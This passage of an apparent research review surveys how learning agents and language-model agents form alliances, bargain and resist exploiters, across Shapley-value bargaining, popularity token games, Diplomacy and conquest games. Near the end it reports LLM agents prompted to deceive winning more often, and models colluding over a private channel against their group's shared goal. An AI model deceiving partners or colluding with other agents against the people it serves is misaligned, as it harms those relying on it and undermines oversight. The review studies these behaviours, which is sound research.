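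To judge the agents' shares, Bachrach and colleagues used the Shapley value, a measure of how much each agent contributes. Imagine that the agents join a team one at a time, in a random order, and that each gets credit for the value it adds on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_\pi(i))\right],$$

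where $n$ is the number of agents, $S_\pi(i)$ is the set of agents that arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$, and $v$ is what a group can earn.

Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, two parties have 49 each, a third has 2, and a government needs at least 50. No party can govern alone, but any two can. If the parties join a government one at a time, the second to join always gives it enough seats. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have equal power, with a Shapley value of one third, even though the smallest has only 2 seats.

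Any two of the three hunters can take the stag, so all three are in the same position. If the stag is worth 10 points, each hunter has a Shapley value of 3.33. In a three-way hunt, Y gets 6 points, far more than his contribution justifies, which leaves the others with far too little at 2 points each. If Y were indispensable and needed only one partner, his Shapley value would rise to 6.67.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes the Shapley value, which measures what an agent contributes on average, from the core, which shows what agents can insist on. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether an agent can get that share. When any two of three agents can win, the Shapley value is an equal split, even though the core is empty. When one agent is indispensable and needs only one of the other two, the core gives it everything, because the other two can only compete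 to be its partner.

Bachrach and colleagues' learners usually earned close to their Shapley values. When some agents had much more power than others, the powerful agents still earned more, but by a smaller margin than the Shapley values predicted, so the weakest agents did better than expected. An agent's power depended on how many winning teams it could complete, so an agent with low weight was not necessarily weak. Learners earned 20.3 per cent of the reward on average, while a bot programmed to expect shares in proportion to weight earned 17.8 per cent in their place.

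It isn't clear why the shares were more equal than predicted. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley value made no visible difference, so they weren't simply misjudging their own strength. Strategic play doesn't obviously explain it either. Bachrach and colleagues calculated what perfectly rational players would do in a version with a fixed number of rounds. In their example, two agents have weights of 0.4, three have weights of 0.2, and a team needs a total of 1. The heavier agents would each expect 31.5 per cent of the reward and the lighter ones 12.4 per cent each, which is slightly less equal than the Shapley values of 30 and 13.3 per cent. Bachrach and colleagues suspect that learning is responsible, since each agent has to keep adjusting to others that are also changing.

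A second version of the game is played on a 15-by-15 grid. Agents form a team by moving onto the same coloured patch, and each sets the share it demands. The game ends when the agents on a patch have enough combined weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward. In one example, the reward is 7, and agents with weights of 7 and 8 win by demanding 3 and 4. The learners' shares again followed the Shapley value fairly closely.

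Bachrach and colleagues then moved the heaviest agent's starting position further from the patches while the others stayed close. Its share fell substantially because the weaker agents had time to make a deal before it arrived. This is probably the closest parallel to the grid-world hunt among these experiments, since in both the strong agent loses out if the weaker ones finish first. But the researchers gave the weaker agents their head start, whereas B and G had to gain theirs by getting Y to step the wrong way. The heaviest agent could also lower its demand, while the rules of the hunt fix Y's share.

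*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony et al., 2022), an overview by DeepMind's game theory team, presents this success alongside the failure in Gifting. The difference makes sense because a player who gives away a chip can be cheated afterwards, unlike a bargainer who accepts an offer.

### Can agents learn whom to trust?

Agents can also form alliances without contracts or bargaining rules if they train with partners whose loyalties vary. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, sorts agents into random groups at the start of each training game. Group members receive random shares of one another's rewards. Each agent gets a noisy report of who shares with whom, and the reports vary in accuracy. An agent that doesn't know whether another agent shares its rewards has to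 judge by that agent's behavior.

After training, Baker removes the sharing and the noise, so the agents play the original selfish game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, purely selfish learners always defected. Agents trained with varied loyalties cooperated with one another but defected against a player that always defected. When three agents took turns playing, one that had sat out until the last round usually defected against a player it had watched defect.

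Baker then changed parts of the training to test what mattered. When both agents received the same noisy report, they never learned to reciprocate and always defected. When their reports differed but were equally accurate, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a player that always defected. A possible difference in how much the agents know therefore seems to matter, because the less informed one has to follow its partner's lead. Playing against older versions of the agents 10 per cent of the time made reciprocity much more stable. With equal sharing and no uncertainty, reciprocity did not emerge.

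Baker tested alliances more directly in a game called Prisoner's Buddy. Each of five agents chooses a partner or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. An agent can therefore earn 3 points in a round by pairing with someone new while its old partner still chooses it. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained to share rewards to varying degrees split into pairs, and many pairs lasted almost the whole game. The pairs were more stable when training had sorted agents into separate groups than when every agent shared at least a little reward with every other.

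The most demanding test was Oasis, a simulated physical world in which three agents compete for food. Each agent loses 1 unit of health per step. A single food source provides 2.1 to 2.7 units per step, enough for two agents but not three. Agents can attack one another, and each hit takes 5 units of health from the target. An agent earns 1 point for every step it survives. When it dies, it loses 100 points and stays out of play for 100 steps.

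Two agents can survive by driving the third away from the food, but the agents first have to settle who is allied with whom. An alliance can also break down later if one ally gets hurt in a fight, because the other may be tempted to switch to the third agent when it returns at full health.

Selfish learners' deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. When loyalties were most uncertain in training, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in a game, and the agents died less often overall. Baker concludes that two agents had teamed up and mostly kept the third from the food. Selfish agents had the same trouble getting back to the food after dying, but their deaths were not concentrated on one agent, so this difficulty probably doesn't explain the pattern. Agents that knew exactly whom they shared with during training showed weaker signs of forming teams.

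The teams could have cooperated better, since agents that Baker trained in fixed teams of two against one earned more. Training was also slow, taking about 3.8 million games for 1,000 rounds of learning. Oasis shows that learners can form an alliance of two against one. But the excluded agent was no greedier than the other two, so the result doesn't show that learners would choose to exclude an exploiter.

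### Which approach would help the two hunters?

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, HOP, relies on prediction and planning instead. These approaches succeeded in different games, so we can't tell from their results which is best, but each would give B and G something different.

| Approach | What the researchers supply | What the agents learn | Main obstacle in the greedy hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (Hughes and colleagues) | Enforcement | What to promise, and to whom | Y can still join the kill |
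| Bargaining (Bachrach and colleagues) | Binding rules for forming teams and dividing rewards | Which offers to make and accept | Y can make a better offer if shares become negotiable |
| Varied loyalties (Baker) | Partners with random, uncertain interests | Whom to trust | Y hunts reliably, so he may look like a friend |
| Prediction and planning (HOP) | A list of possible goals and a simulation of the game | How agents with each goal tend to move | Y can predict and plan too |

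A contract would remove the fear of waiting for an ally who never comes, but it could also reveal the plan to Y. Agents in Hughes and colleagues' game can see the contracts that others offered on the previous step. If Y could read that B and G had agreed to meet at the left-hand stag, he would go there too, and they would lose the advantage of his not knowing where they would meet. B and G would need a private contract, or one signed too late for Y to catch up.

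Baker's agents would not need to announce anything, but they might trust the wrong partner. Y turns up, helps with the kill and never attacks anyone. An agent that has learned to reward this behaviour has no reason to oppose him until it considers its share of the meat. Training would have to include partners who cooperate fully in the hunt and then take too much, so that the agents learned to judge a partner by how he divides the meat as well as how he hunts.

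## Can a group of agents stop exploiters that attack its weakest members?

A group of agents can stop exploiters that attack its weakest members one at a time. In experiments testing this, agents that evolved among random partners survived mainly by hoarding, which left them poor. Agents that evolved alongside copies of themselves learned to fight back and ended up much richer.

### A game of popularity

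The experiments use the Junior High Game, a token game that Skaggs and colleagues designed to model a small society. Here, ten players start with a popularity of 100 each and have 20 tokens to spend every round.

A gift raises the receiver's popularity but not the giver's. An attack lowers the victim's popularity and raises the attacker's. A kept token roughly maintains its owner's popularity and defends against attacks. Every token's effect is proportional to its user's popularity.

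Skaggs and colleagues multiply the effect of a kept token by 0.95, a gift by 1.3 and an undefended attack by 1.6. The latest round has a weight of one fifth in a player's popularity, and earlier rounds account for the rest. With these settings, a player that keeps everything and is never attacked loses about 1 per cent of its popularity per round and ends a 30-round game with about 74. If all ten players gave everything away and received as much in return, each would gain about 6 per cent per round and end with about 574.

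Players therefore gain far more from trading than from hoarding, but a player that gives everything away has no defence. An attack succeeds if the attackers' tokens, weighted by their popularity, outweigh the tokens the victim has kept. A lone attacker gains nothing from an equally popular player that keeps all its tokens. Two such attackers can succeed together, though the victim's defence reduces what they take.

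### Two thieves against eight

The exploiters are programs called CATs, short for Conspiring Autonomous Thieves. They don't learn anything. In the first round each CAT keeps all its tokens, which protects it and identifies it to other CATs. From then on, the CATs jointly attack the weakest player outside their group and move on to the next when that player has nothing left.

Unlike the greedy hunter, these exploiters are an alliance of two players, called CATs, and each starts with no more popularity than anyone else. The other eight players start with four fifths of the total popularity, so they could easily overpower the CATs together, but if they don't cooperate, the CATs can ruin them all.

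Skaggs and colleagues tested this with eight agents that use an algorithm called Community-Aware Behavior (CAB). A CAB agent uses past exchanges to work out which players belong together, then picks a group to try to be part of. It decides how many tokens to keep and whether to attack anyone, and gives the rest to members of its group. Numerical parameters control each step and determine, for example, how readily the agent avenges an attack on a friend.

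The researchers set these parameters with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random agents, lets them play, and breeds the next generation from the most successful ones, with some mutation. For comparison, they also set the parameters of one kind of agent by hand.

| Where the parameters came from | Evolved with CATs present? | Agents' final popularity | CATs' final popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
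| Evolved from random settings | No | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved from random settings | Yes | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand | – | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Evolved from the hand-set agents | No | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Evolved from the hand-set agents | Yes | 19.6 | 125.1 |

The hand-set agents retaliate against anyone who attacks a friend. In a typical game, the CATs badly weakened several of them, but all eight survived and then grew rich by trading. CAB agents can therefore beat the CATs, but evolution did not produce agents that did. When evolution started from agents that already could, they lost the ability, even with CATs present.

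Skaggs and colleagues explain that evolution selected agents by their individual success, which made them less likely to attack anyone. Avenging a friend has the same free-rider problem as punishing a defector at a loss to oneself, because players that take no risk also benefit.

The agents did learn from the CATs to hoard their tokens. Their final popularity of 71.5 is close to the 74 that a player would have after keeping everything for 30 undisturbed rounds. Kretchmer and Crandall (2026) report in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* that such agents keep about 90 per cent of their tokens.

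Whether hoarding also stops the CATs seems to depend on how they behave. In Skaggs and colleagues' test, the CATs finished at 65.3, only slightly below their intended victims. When Kretchmer and Crandall tested evolved agents of this kind, the agents again ended near 72, but the CATs ended at 0.4. The earlier CATs used only the tokens they needed to ruin their target and kept the rest. The later ones used all their tokens to attack in every round after the first, so poor returns probably ruined them.

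### Fear, talk and familiar partners

Kretchmer and Crandall gave CAB agents two new abilities, fear and chat, and also changed whom they trained with.

Fear is a score for how dangerous another group $G$ looks:

$$F_G = \frac{1}{4}\left(\theta_a F_G^{\text{aggression}} + \theta_s F_G^{\text{size}} + \theta_g F_G^{\text{growth}} + \theta_c F_G^{\text{contagion}}\right).$$

Aggression is the share of the group's influence on other players that has been harmful. Size is 0 if the group is no more popular than the agent's own, 0.5 if it is one and a half times as popular, and 1 if it is at least twice as popular. Growth compares the two groups' recent gains in the same way, and contagion counts the players who have said they are afraid. The four weights $\theta$ and the threshold for the score evolve with the agent's other parameters. If the score passes the threshold, the agent can attack the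 group, keep more tokens or carry on as before. It attacks only if it expects enough others to join in.

Agents can send each other free, non-binding chat messages. An agent can propose a group, accept or refuse a proposal, announce how it will use its tokens, accuse another player, or say whom it fears. Each agent also tracks how much it trusts other players. Its trust in a player rises when that player gives what it promised, and falls when that player breaks a promise or another player the agent trusts accuses it.

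The third change was to the training partners. Skaggs and colleagues had judged each agent by its results in games with others drawn at random from the evolving pool. Kretchmer and Crandall compared this with training in which all the partners were copies of the agent, and with training in which half were. Every training game lasted 30 rounds and included two CATs. Each pool held 100 agents, and each agent played 100 games per generation for 200 generations.

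They evolved 12 versions of the agents, with fear, chat, both or neither under each kind of training. They tested each version in 100 games with eight agents and two CATs, and in another 100 with ten agents and no CATs. They counted a CAT as stopped if its final popularity was below 5.

| Training partners | Abilities | Popularity against CATs | CATs stopped (%) | Tokens kept against CATs (%) | Popularity without CATs |
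|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Neither | 81 | 95.6 | 81 | 123 |
| Random | Chat | 85 | 99.1 | 80 | 119 |
| Random | Fear | 73 | 96.8 | 83 | 131 |
| Random | Both | 96 | 99.5 | 74 | 143 |
| Copies | Neither | 149 | 93.4 | 44 | 283 |
| Copies | Chat | 181 | 97.1 | 34 | 265 |
| Copies | Fear | 147 | 96.3 | 42 | 243 |
| Copies | Both | 176 | 98.1 | 38 | 255 |
| Half copies | Neither | 136 | 96.1 | 48 | 240 |
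| Half copies | Chat | 153 | 97.7 | 45 | 226 |
| Half copies | Fear | 135 | 94.9 | 49 | 225 |
| Half copies | Both | 160 | 98.1 | 40 | 218 |

### Surviving is not the same as prospering

All 12 versions stopped more than 93 per cent of the CATs, so they differ little on this measure. The version that stopped the most, at 99.5 per cent, ended with a popularity of only 96, slightly below where it started, while the version that stopped the fewest ended at 149. Counting only defeated CATs would therefore rank these two in the wrong order.

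Agents that trained with random partners kept about four fifths of their tokens. They stayed cautious even in games without CATs, where they still kept between 56 and 66 per cent. In those games, agents that had trained with copies kept 12 to 19 per cent and gave most of the rest away.

The agents that trained with copies spent only 4 or 5 per cent of their tokens on attacks, but this may be enough to defeat a player. Over 30 rounds, 4 per cent of eight players' tokens equals one player's entire supply for almost ten rounds. A CAT that spends all its tokens on attacks also has no defence, so every token the others spend attacking it counts in full.

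The weakest members may still suffer before help arrives. In a typical game without fear or chat, the CATs brought down two of the eight agents. The others then eliminated the CATs and gained popularity together, except for one that fell out with the main group. Some players can therefore be ruined even when the average popularity is 149. The CATs also lowered that average, which was 283 when the same version of the agents played without them.

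Training partners had by far the largest effect on popularity, both against CATs ($F(2,100) = 1122.8$, $p < 0.001$) and without them ($F(2,100) = 1401.0$, $p < 0.001$). Against CATs, agents trained with copies did significantly better than those trained with half copies, and both did significantly better than those trained with random partners. Chat also helped against CATs ($F(1,100) = 228.2$, $p < 0.001$). Fear alone had no significant effect. Its published values, $F = 0.3$ and $p = 0.93$, are inconsistent with each other, but neither is significant.

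These tests compare games, so even many games between agents from one pool can't show whether repeating the evolution would give the same result. The consistency across versions is more reassuring. Each kind of training produced four separate pools, and the worst result with copies or half copies, 135, is well above the best with random partners, 96. Versions with chat beat the matching versions without it in all six comparisons against CATs. Fear raised popularity in two of six comparisons and lowered it in four.

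Without CATs, chat did little good. It slightly lowered popularity in four of the six comparisons, including both comparisons without fear among agents that trained with copies or half copies. Chat seems more useful for organising against an enemy than for getting along.

### What if a partner turns later?

CATs are easy to recognise because they start attacking in the second round. The trained agents had more trouble with partners that cooperated first and attacked once they were strong.

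These partners were human-like agents from an earlier study. In *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, Skaggs and Crandall (2025) fitted CAB parameters to records of people playing the Junior High Game. They evolved 100 different parameterisations to capture the variety of human play, because agents that all copied the average player gave too much and attacked too little. Groups of these agents resembled human groups on most of 11 measures, such as inequality and reciprocity, but the agents' behaviour changed less from round to round.

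Eight experienced players then tried to tell the agents from people. They were right 56.7 per cent of the time, about the same as the 57.1 per cent expected from guessing. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the imitation is convincing. The people in these games used 15 per cent of their tokens for attacks, compared with 5 per cent for the agents, so real opponents could be more aggressive.

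The human-like agents dealt poorly with CATs. Eight of them stopped about half and ended at 57 on average. But they did well against Kretchmer and Crandall's agents when five of each played together without CATs. The figures below are for agents that had trained with copies.

| Abilities | Trained agents' popularity | Human-like agents' popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 321 |
| Fear | 184 | 285 |
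| Chat | 230 | 244 |
| Both | 227 | 222 |

In many of these games, all the agents grew rich together. In others, a few human-like agents became powerful and then wiped out the trained agents, along with some of their own kind. Kretchmer and Crandall never saw a trained agent do this after becoming powerful. Without chat, the trained agents often failed to stop these attacks. The gap between the two groups nearly closed when agents could chat, perhaps because the trained agents could then organise among themselves.

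By the time a strong partner attacks, it may be too late to resist. The fear score includes growth so that agents can respond sooner, but the evolved agents didn't use it this way. They trained only against CATs, so they had little reason to fear a friendly player that was becoming powerful. Kretchmer and Crandall suggest adding human-like agents to the training games. But agents that were wary of growth would also be wary of good partners, because every successful trading partner in this game grows.

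People also join the stronger side. In one game from the earlier study, two people fell out. Five of the other players, three of them human-like agents, joined in against the less well-connected person, who stayed weak for the rest of the game. The human-like agents can evidently form a coalition, but they did not form this one to protect a weak player.

Even a society that resists exploiters may not get rid of them. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) let successful strategies spread through a population playing the same game. One strategy, Parasite, attacks a target until it is too weak to be worth robbing and then finds another. When agents could track only their own dealings with each player, Parasites settled at 30 to 40 per cent of the population, alongside agents that returned favours. When agents could also observe dealings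 between others, cooperation became normal, but limited exploitation of weaker players often still benefited the exploiter. By contrast, the number of CATs in Kretchmer and Crandall's study was fixed at two, however well they did.

### Could strangers learn to do this?

Training with copies works because it changes who benefits from a counter-attack. Suppose each agent that joins one loses $c$ and gives all eight members of the group a benefit $b$. An agent among strangers gains $b - c$ from its own decision to join, so it benefits only if $b > c$. Eight copies all make the same decision, so each gains $8b - c$ if they join. If only four of the eight are copies, each copy gains $4b - c$ when they join. If $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 3, joining dies out among strangers but spreads in the other two cases. Real counter-attacks are more complicated, but this may be why training with half copies gave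 results much closer to training with all copies than to training with random partners.

The condition is realistic for artificial agents when one developer runs many instances of the same program, since the developer can train them together and expect them to meet again in use. It is much less realistic when agents from different developers meet, because an agent that attacks a thief and relies on everyone else to do the same may end up fighting alone.

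The tests against CATs don't show how the agents would cope with strangers. Kretchmer and Crandall drew the players in each test from the 25 best agents in a single pool. After 200 generations together, these agents may have been very similar, though not necessarily identical. The games with human-like agents included strangers but no CATs. A more informative test would put four trained agents, four human-like ones and two CATs in the same game. The trained agents would then have to fight back on their own or win the support of the human-like agents, which had never learned to respond to their messages.

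Training with half copies may be the better choice for an agent that will meet strangers. In the tests, it lowered popularity only modestly, by 13 points against CATs without fear or chat and by 28 points with chat alone. Nobody has yet shown that it helps when the other half of the group comes from outside the pool.

Agents that work well with their own kind could also threaten everyone else. The CATs all follow one rule, recognise each other by their opening move and never attack one another. Kretchmer and Crandall's agents were trained to maximise their own popularity, and that goal does not rule out robbing outsiders if the agents gain popularity by it.

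## Do language-model agents ally against a stronger or greedier player?

Language-model agents readily form alliances, but there is little evidence that they ally because another player is strong or greedy. In 2023 they failed to unite even against an invader. The best newer models win about as often as people do in a game of bargaining and conquest, but the published examples mostly show them teaming up against whichever player is blocking them.

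### The players who did not unite

In Mukobi and colleagues' variant of *Diplomacy*, a country earns a point each year for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. For example, a country with five centres and two units earns 3 points. A country therefore scores more by disarming, as long as nobody invades. The game lasts ten years, and players exchange three rounds of messages per turn.

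The exploiter combined two programs. GPT-4 controlled it until the other countries had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. It then switched to a program that other researchers had trained to play ordinary *Diplomacy* without messages. Once it held more than ten centres, or with two years left, it switched back to GPT-4 and disarmed. Mukobi and colleagues had first tried prompting a language model to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

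A single exploiter was able to profit at the others' expense. The victims left their centres badly defended and went on disarming next to openly aggressive neighbours. They also didn't organise specific countermeasures with one another, though they had good reason to. Six countries with ten units between them average fewer than two each, so none could do much alone, but together they may have outnumbered the exploiter, which had been disarming too.

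In Mukobi and colleagues' simplified game, disarming early is safe only if the other countries would jointly punish any country that cheats. The language models disarmed without a plan for joint punishment. Countries that keep their units until the last winter don't need such a plan, but they collect points only once.

This exploiter attacked and grew strong, but the other players did not unite against it for either reason. The experiment included only one game for each choice of exploiter, so the size of the exploiter's gain is uncertain.

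### How do newer models bargain?

O'Neill and colleagues tested more recent models in their conquest game, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the board's 12 territories form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control movement across the middle. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and place up to two troops on other players' territories to support them. Players can break deals, and the only deterrent is how the others might react.

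Forty people from a university played 82 games, each against three AI agents. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with an AI agent in the person's seat, first using a mixture of six models and then only Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Measure | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won (%) | 41.5 | 22.0 | 44.6 |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal (%) | 73.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
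| Deals accepted without a counteroffer (%) | 56.3 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept (%) | 65.4 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Opponents negotiated with, per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

(The paper also gives the first figure for deals as 83.5 per cent in one place, which is still well below the models' rates.)

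People received more than five promises of troops for each one they made, while the models made more promises than they received. The models also agreed to almost everything, so both a weak player looking for an ally and an exploiter would find them easy to recruit.

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than language models, but their tests support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro ($p = 0.00062$). The difference between people and the mixed models could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.43$). In the greedy hunt, G is worth waiting for if he turns up more than half the time, even when Y always does. All three groups in the table kept their promises more than half the time, although keeping a promise in a conquest game may be easier or harder than meeting at a stag.

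### Did anyone gang up on the leader?

O'Neill and colleagues don't report how often players allied against whoever was ahead. Everyone has a reason to stop a player who is about to win, but they may not know who that is, because objectives are secret and most of the map is hidden. The rules also reward attacks on weak players, because eliminating an opponent immediately earns extra troops.

The published examples look more like alliances of convenience. In a sample prompt, Green talks to Yellow on the first turn about Red's position in the Northeast, and Yellow agrees to an attack. No player has had time to get ahead, and Yellow's secret objective includes the Northeast, where Red holds a territory, so Yellow would want Red out of the region however weak Red was.

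In another game, the exploiter, Yellow, hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, who pretended to forgive him, kept using his support, and then betrayed him to win on turn 17. Blue and Green would probably have done better to unite against Yellow, but players in this game talk only in pairs, so neither could see what Yellow was telling the other.

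In the experiment that comes closest to testing greed, O'Neill and colleagues told one agent to propose deals that favoured itself, even at the risk of a refusal. It won 30.9 per cent of its games, compared with 22.2 per cent for an agent with the normal instructions ($p = 0.024$). The share of deals that went through without a counteroffer fell from 68.5 to 51.5 per cent, so its opponents either bargained harder or needed a second proposal before they agreed. But they didn't exclude it, since it closed a deal in 95.1 per cent of its negotiations, slightly more than with the normal instructions.

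Dishonesty also helped an agent win. An agent encouraged to deceive did so in 83 per cent of its negotiations, up from 21 per cent, and won 32.7 per cent of its games. If the other three united against it, they did so too rarely to cancel out its gains.

These results are evidence of weak resistance to a greedy or dishonest partner, but they aren't conclusive. A lopsided deal can be worth accepting if it helps both players against the other two. Each opponent also saw only its own conversations, so it couldn't easily tell that the same agent was making demands of everyone. The results also don't show whether the others attacked the greedy agent more often, which would be the clearest sign of an alliance against it.

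Researchers could use the records of these games to test whether agents ally against a stronger or greedier player. O'Neill and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to extract every agreement from the conversations, including who promised to attack whom. They say they plan to release the data from the games without human players. For each joint attack, researchers could check whether the target held the most territory at the time, had demanded the most, had broken the most promises, or occupied land the attackers needed.

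### Do models learn to rally others against a common enemy?

Players of ordinary *Diplomacy* often win allies by pointing to a shared enemy. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in a language model as it learned the game. They trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 point for each supply centre gained, minus 1 for each lost, plus a small bonus for sending messages.

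Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed during training. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They ran the game transcripts through a second language model, picked out features that became more or less active as training went on, and had a language model describe groups of related features. One resulting hypothesis, "Coalition Building", was that agents increasingly presented alliances as "us" against a shared adversary.

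Volunteers then tested 18 hypotheses by reading two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessing which came later. With the coalition hypothesis to guide them, they were right 75 per cent of the time, 27 percentage points more than without a hypothesis.

This is only partial support, because the test used five pairs of extracts and the paper gives no significance test for this hypothesis alone. The gain also may not compare results on the same extracts. For all 18 hypotheses, the published gain is the accuracy minus about 48 points, so the baseline appears to be one average for the whole study rather than the volunteers' results on these five pairs.

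A more serious problem is that the researchers chose extracts in which the features were active, so that the volunteers would have something relevant to look at. A volunteer who has been told that talk of common enemies increases with training will tend to pick a passage full of it, and will often be right even if such talk has become no more common overall. The main evidence of an increase is therefore the original correlation between the features and training time, which comes from a single successful training run.

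A related feature responds to appeals to a "common threat". In an automated test with three language models as judges, it raised the judges' accuracy by 20 points, but the increase was not statistically significant ($p = 0.337$).

### Who was the common enemy?

All these tests concern what the model wrote, not whether anyone joined it in an attack. The published messages give some idea of whom it wanted to attack. Another hypothesis, based on summaries of whole games, was that the model increasingly moved against Germany and refused German offers of a demilitarised zone. With this hypothesis, the volunteers guessed correctly 89 per cent of the time. In the sample messages the model plays France, which borders Germany and competes with it for Burgundy. Germany looks like a convenient target, since nothing in the study suggests that it was usually the strongest country.

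In one sample message, offered as a good example of coalition building, France invites another country to unite against Austria. France also writes, "My conquest of Germany is nearly complete", so it is a rising power recruiting help for its next war. The recipient might have had more reason to join Austria against France, as the two weaker landowners joined against the strongest.

Yan and colleagues also tried giving this kind of advice to an untrained model. They added ten habits from their hypotheses to its instructions, with examples. One habit was building coalitions against common threats. The model averaged 43.65 over ten games with the advice and 38.20 over ten games without it. They report $p = 0.006$, but their test statistic fits 20 games in each condition. With ten, the same averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.06. The model also received all ten pieces of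 advice at once, so we can't tell from this result whether coalition building helped.

### Do agents act on a private agreement?

An alliance depends on its members doing what they agreed to do. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined this in groups of agents that were supposed to share a single goal, such as assigning software tasks or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. They looked for collusion, where some agents coordinate in a way that serves another goal and harms the shared one.

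They describe an agent's priorities with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $F_n(\mathbf{x})$ is how well a joint decision $\mathbf{x}$ serves the whole group and $F_c(\mathbf{x})$ how well it serves the colluders, the agent acts as if it were maximising

$$(1-\lambda)\,F_n(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,F_c(\mathbf{x}).$$

An agent with $\lambda = 0$ pursues only the whole group's interests, and one with $\lambda = 1$ pursues only the colluders'. The researchers use $\lambda$, which the language models don't calculate, to compare the agents' instructions with their behavior.

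In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to favour each other. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. In what the researchers call "collusion on paper", agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose actions that didn't carry out the plan.

Such a gap would ruin an alliance between B and G. It is also a reason to be careful with Yan and colleagues' results, because a model could learn to talk about common enemies without getting better at fighting them together.

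Collusion is hard to tell apart from clumsiness or ordinary teamwork. Two agents can harm the shared goal just by coordinating badly, so Nakamura and colleagues also measured how much the pair gained and had a language model judge the messages. In their sample message from a pair not told to collude, one agent claims a poster-making task and suggests that the other take something else to avoid duplicating work, which most teams would welcome.

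No player in the test starts out stronger or takes an unfair share, so these pairs weren't resisting anyone. The two players come together because they share a channel, and if they do gain at the group's expense, they are exploiting the other players.

### Which groups do models say they prefer?

Guo and colleagues asked language models directly which group they wanted to be in. The six agents were 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, two of each. The agents had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and sorted themselves into groups before answering a question.

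In each round, an agent compared its current group with another and said which it preferred, and one agent could move. The process ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues then checked whether the result was Nash-stable, meaning that no agent wanted to switch groups on its own. They asked every agent about each possible move three times and took the majority answer.

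When asked a plain question, the agents reached a stable grouping in 41.8 per cent of 400 attempts. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and prompting them to work through each group's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2 per cent. Of random groupings, 28.3 per cent were stable. Stability was harder to reach with more agents. With the best prompt, the rate fell from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

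The improvement seems to come mainly from the agents giving more consistent answers. When asked the same question again, they repeated their choice 64 per cent of the time with the plain prompt and 86 per cent with the best one. As Guo and colleagues point out, even an agent that always prefers the wrong group helps make the outcome stable.

Most of the agents' choices were wrong by the study's own measure of value. A group's value is the average of its best scores in the three subjects, minus a coordination cost of $0.15k^{1.3}$ for $k$ members, and the members split it equally. The stronger GPT-4 agent would get about 0.57 alone but only 0.19 in the best available pair. Even two agents with perfect scores would get only 0.32 each, less than any of the six could get alone. Under this formula, the only stable outcome is for every agent to stay alone. The groups that formed had 2.1 members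 on average, so "stable" can only mean that the agents said they were content.

The study can't show whether models would leave out a greedy partner, because equal splits mean nobody is greedy. The agents also had no common opponent and joined groups for the other members' skills.

### Why this method would miss the alliance

Guo and colleagues' procedure would not find the alliance of B and G even with a greedy agent, because that alliance is core-stable but not Nash-stable. Agents move one at a time and can join any group, so Y could join B and G uninvited, and B and G could not then leave together. If the three hunters started alone and always chose the group where they would eat more, they would all end up in one group.

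Guo and colleagues' strongest theoretical guarantee assumes that any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the groups. The hunt breaks this assumption too, because Y gains by joining B and G but the hunters' total falls. The guarantee also requires agents to tell better groups from worse ones reliably, with an error margin of no more than about 0.04 in this setting, while the models' margins were between 0.14 and 0.22. Guo and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker result, that a stable grouping should appear at least 35 per cent of the time if the agents' errors are independent.

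*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes tests of the same approach with up to 16 agents, but it also considers only agents that move alone. For weaker agents facing a greedy one, the case that matters is a group breaking away together. The paper leaves this case out because protecting a grouping against it is computationally harder.

### What would a direct test look like?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to vary one language-model player's share or strength while keeping the rest of the game the same, though such an experiment would not be hard to run. This research is moving quickly and uses many names for similar games, so one could exist.

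Researchers could start by having three language models play the landowner game, in which players own 4, 3 and 2 acres and need 5 to make a sale, so any two of them can combine. If the models paired up at random, the two smaller owners would join each other in a third of the deals, compared with about two thirds when people played. With 100 games, the standard error around a rate of one third is about 5 percentage points, so a preference as strong as the human one would be easy to see.

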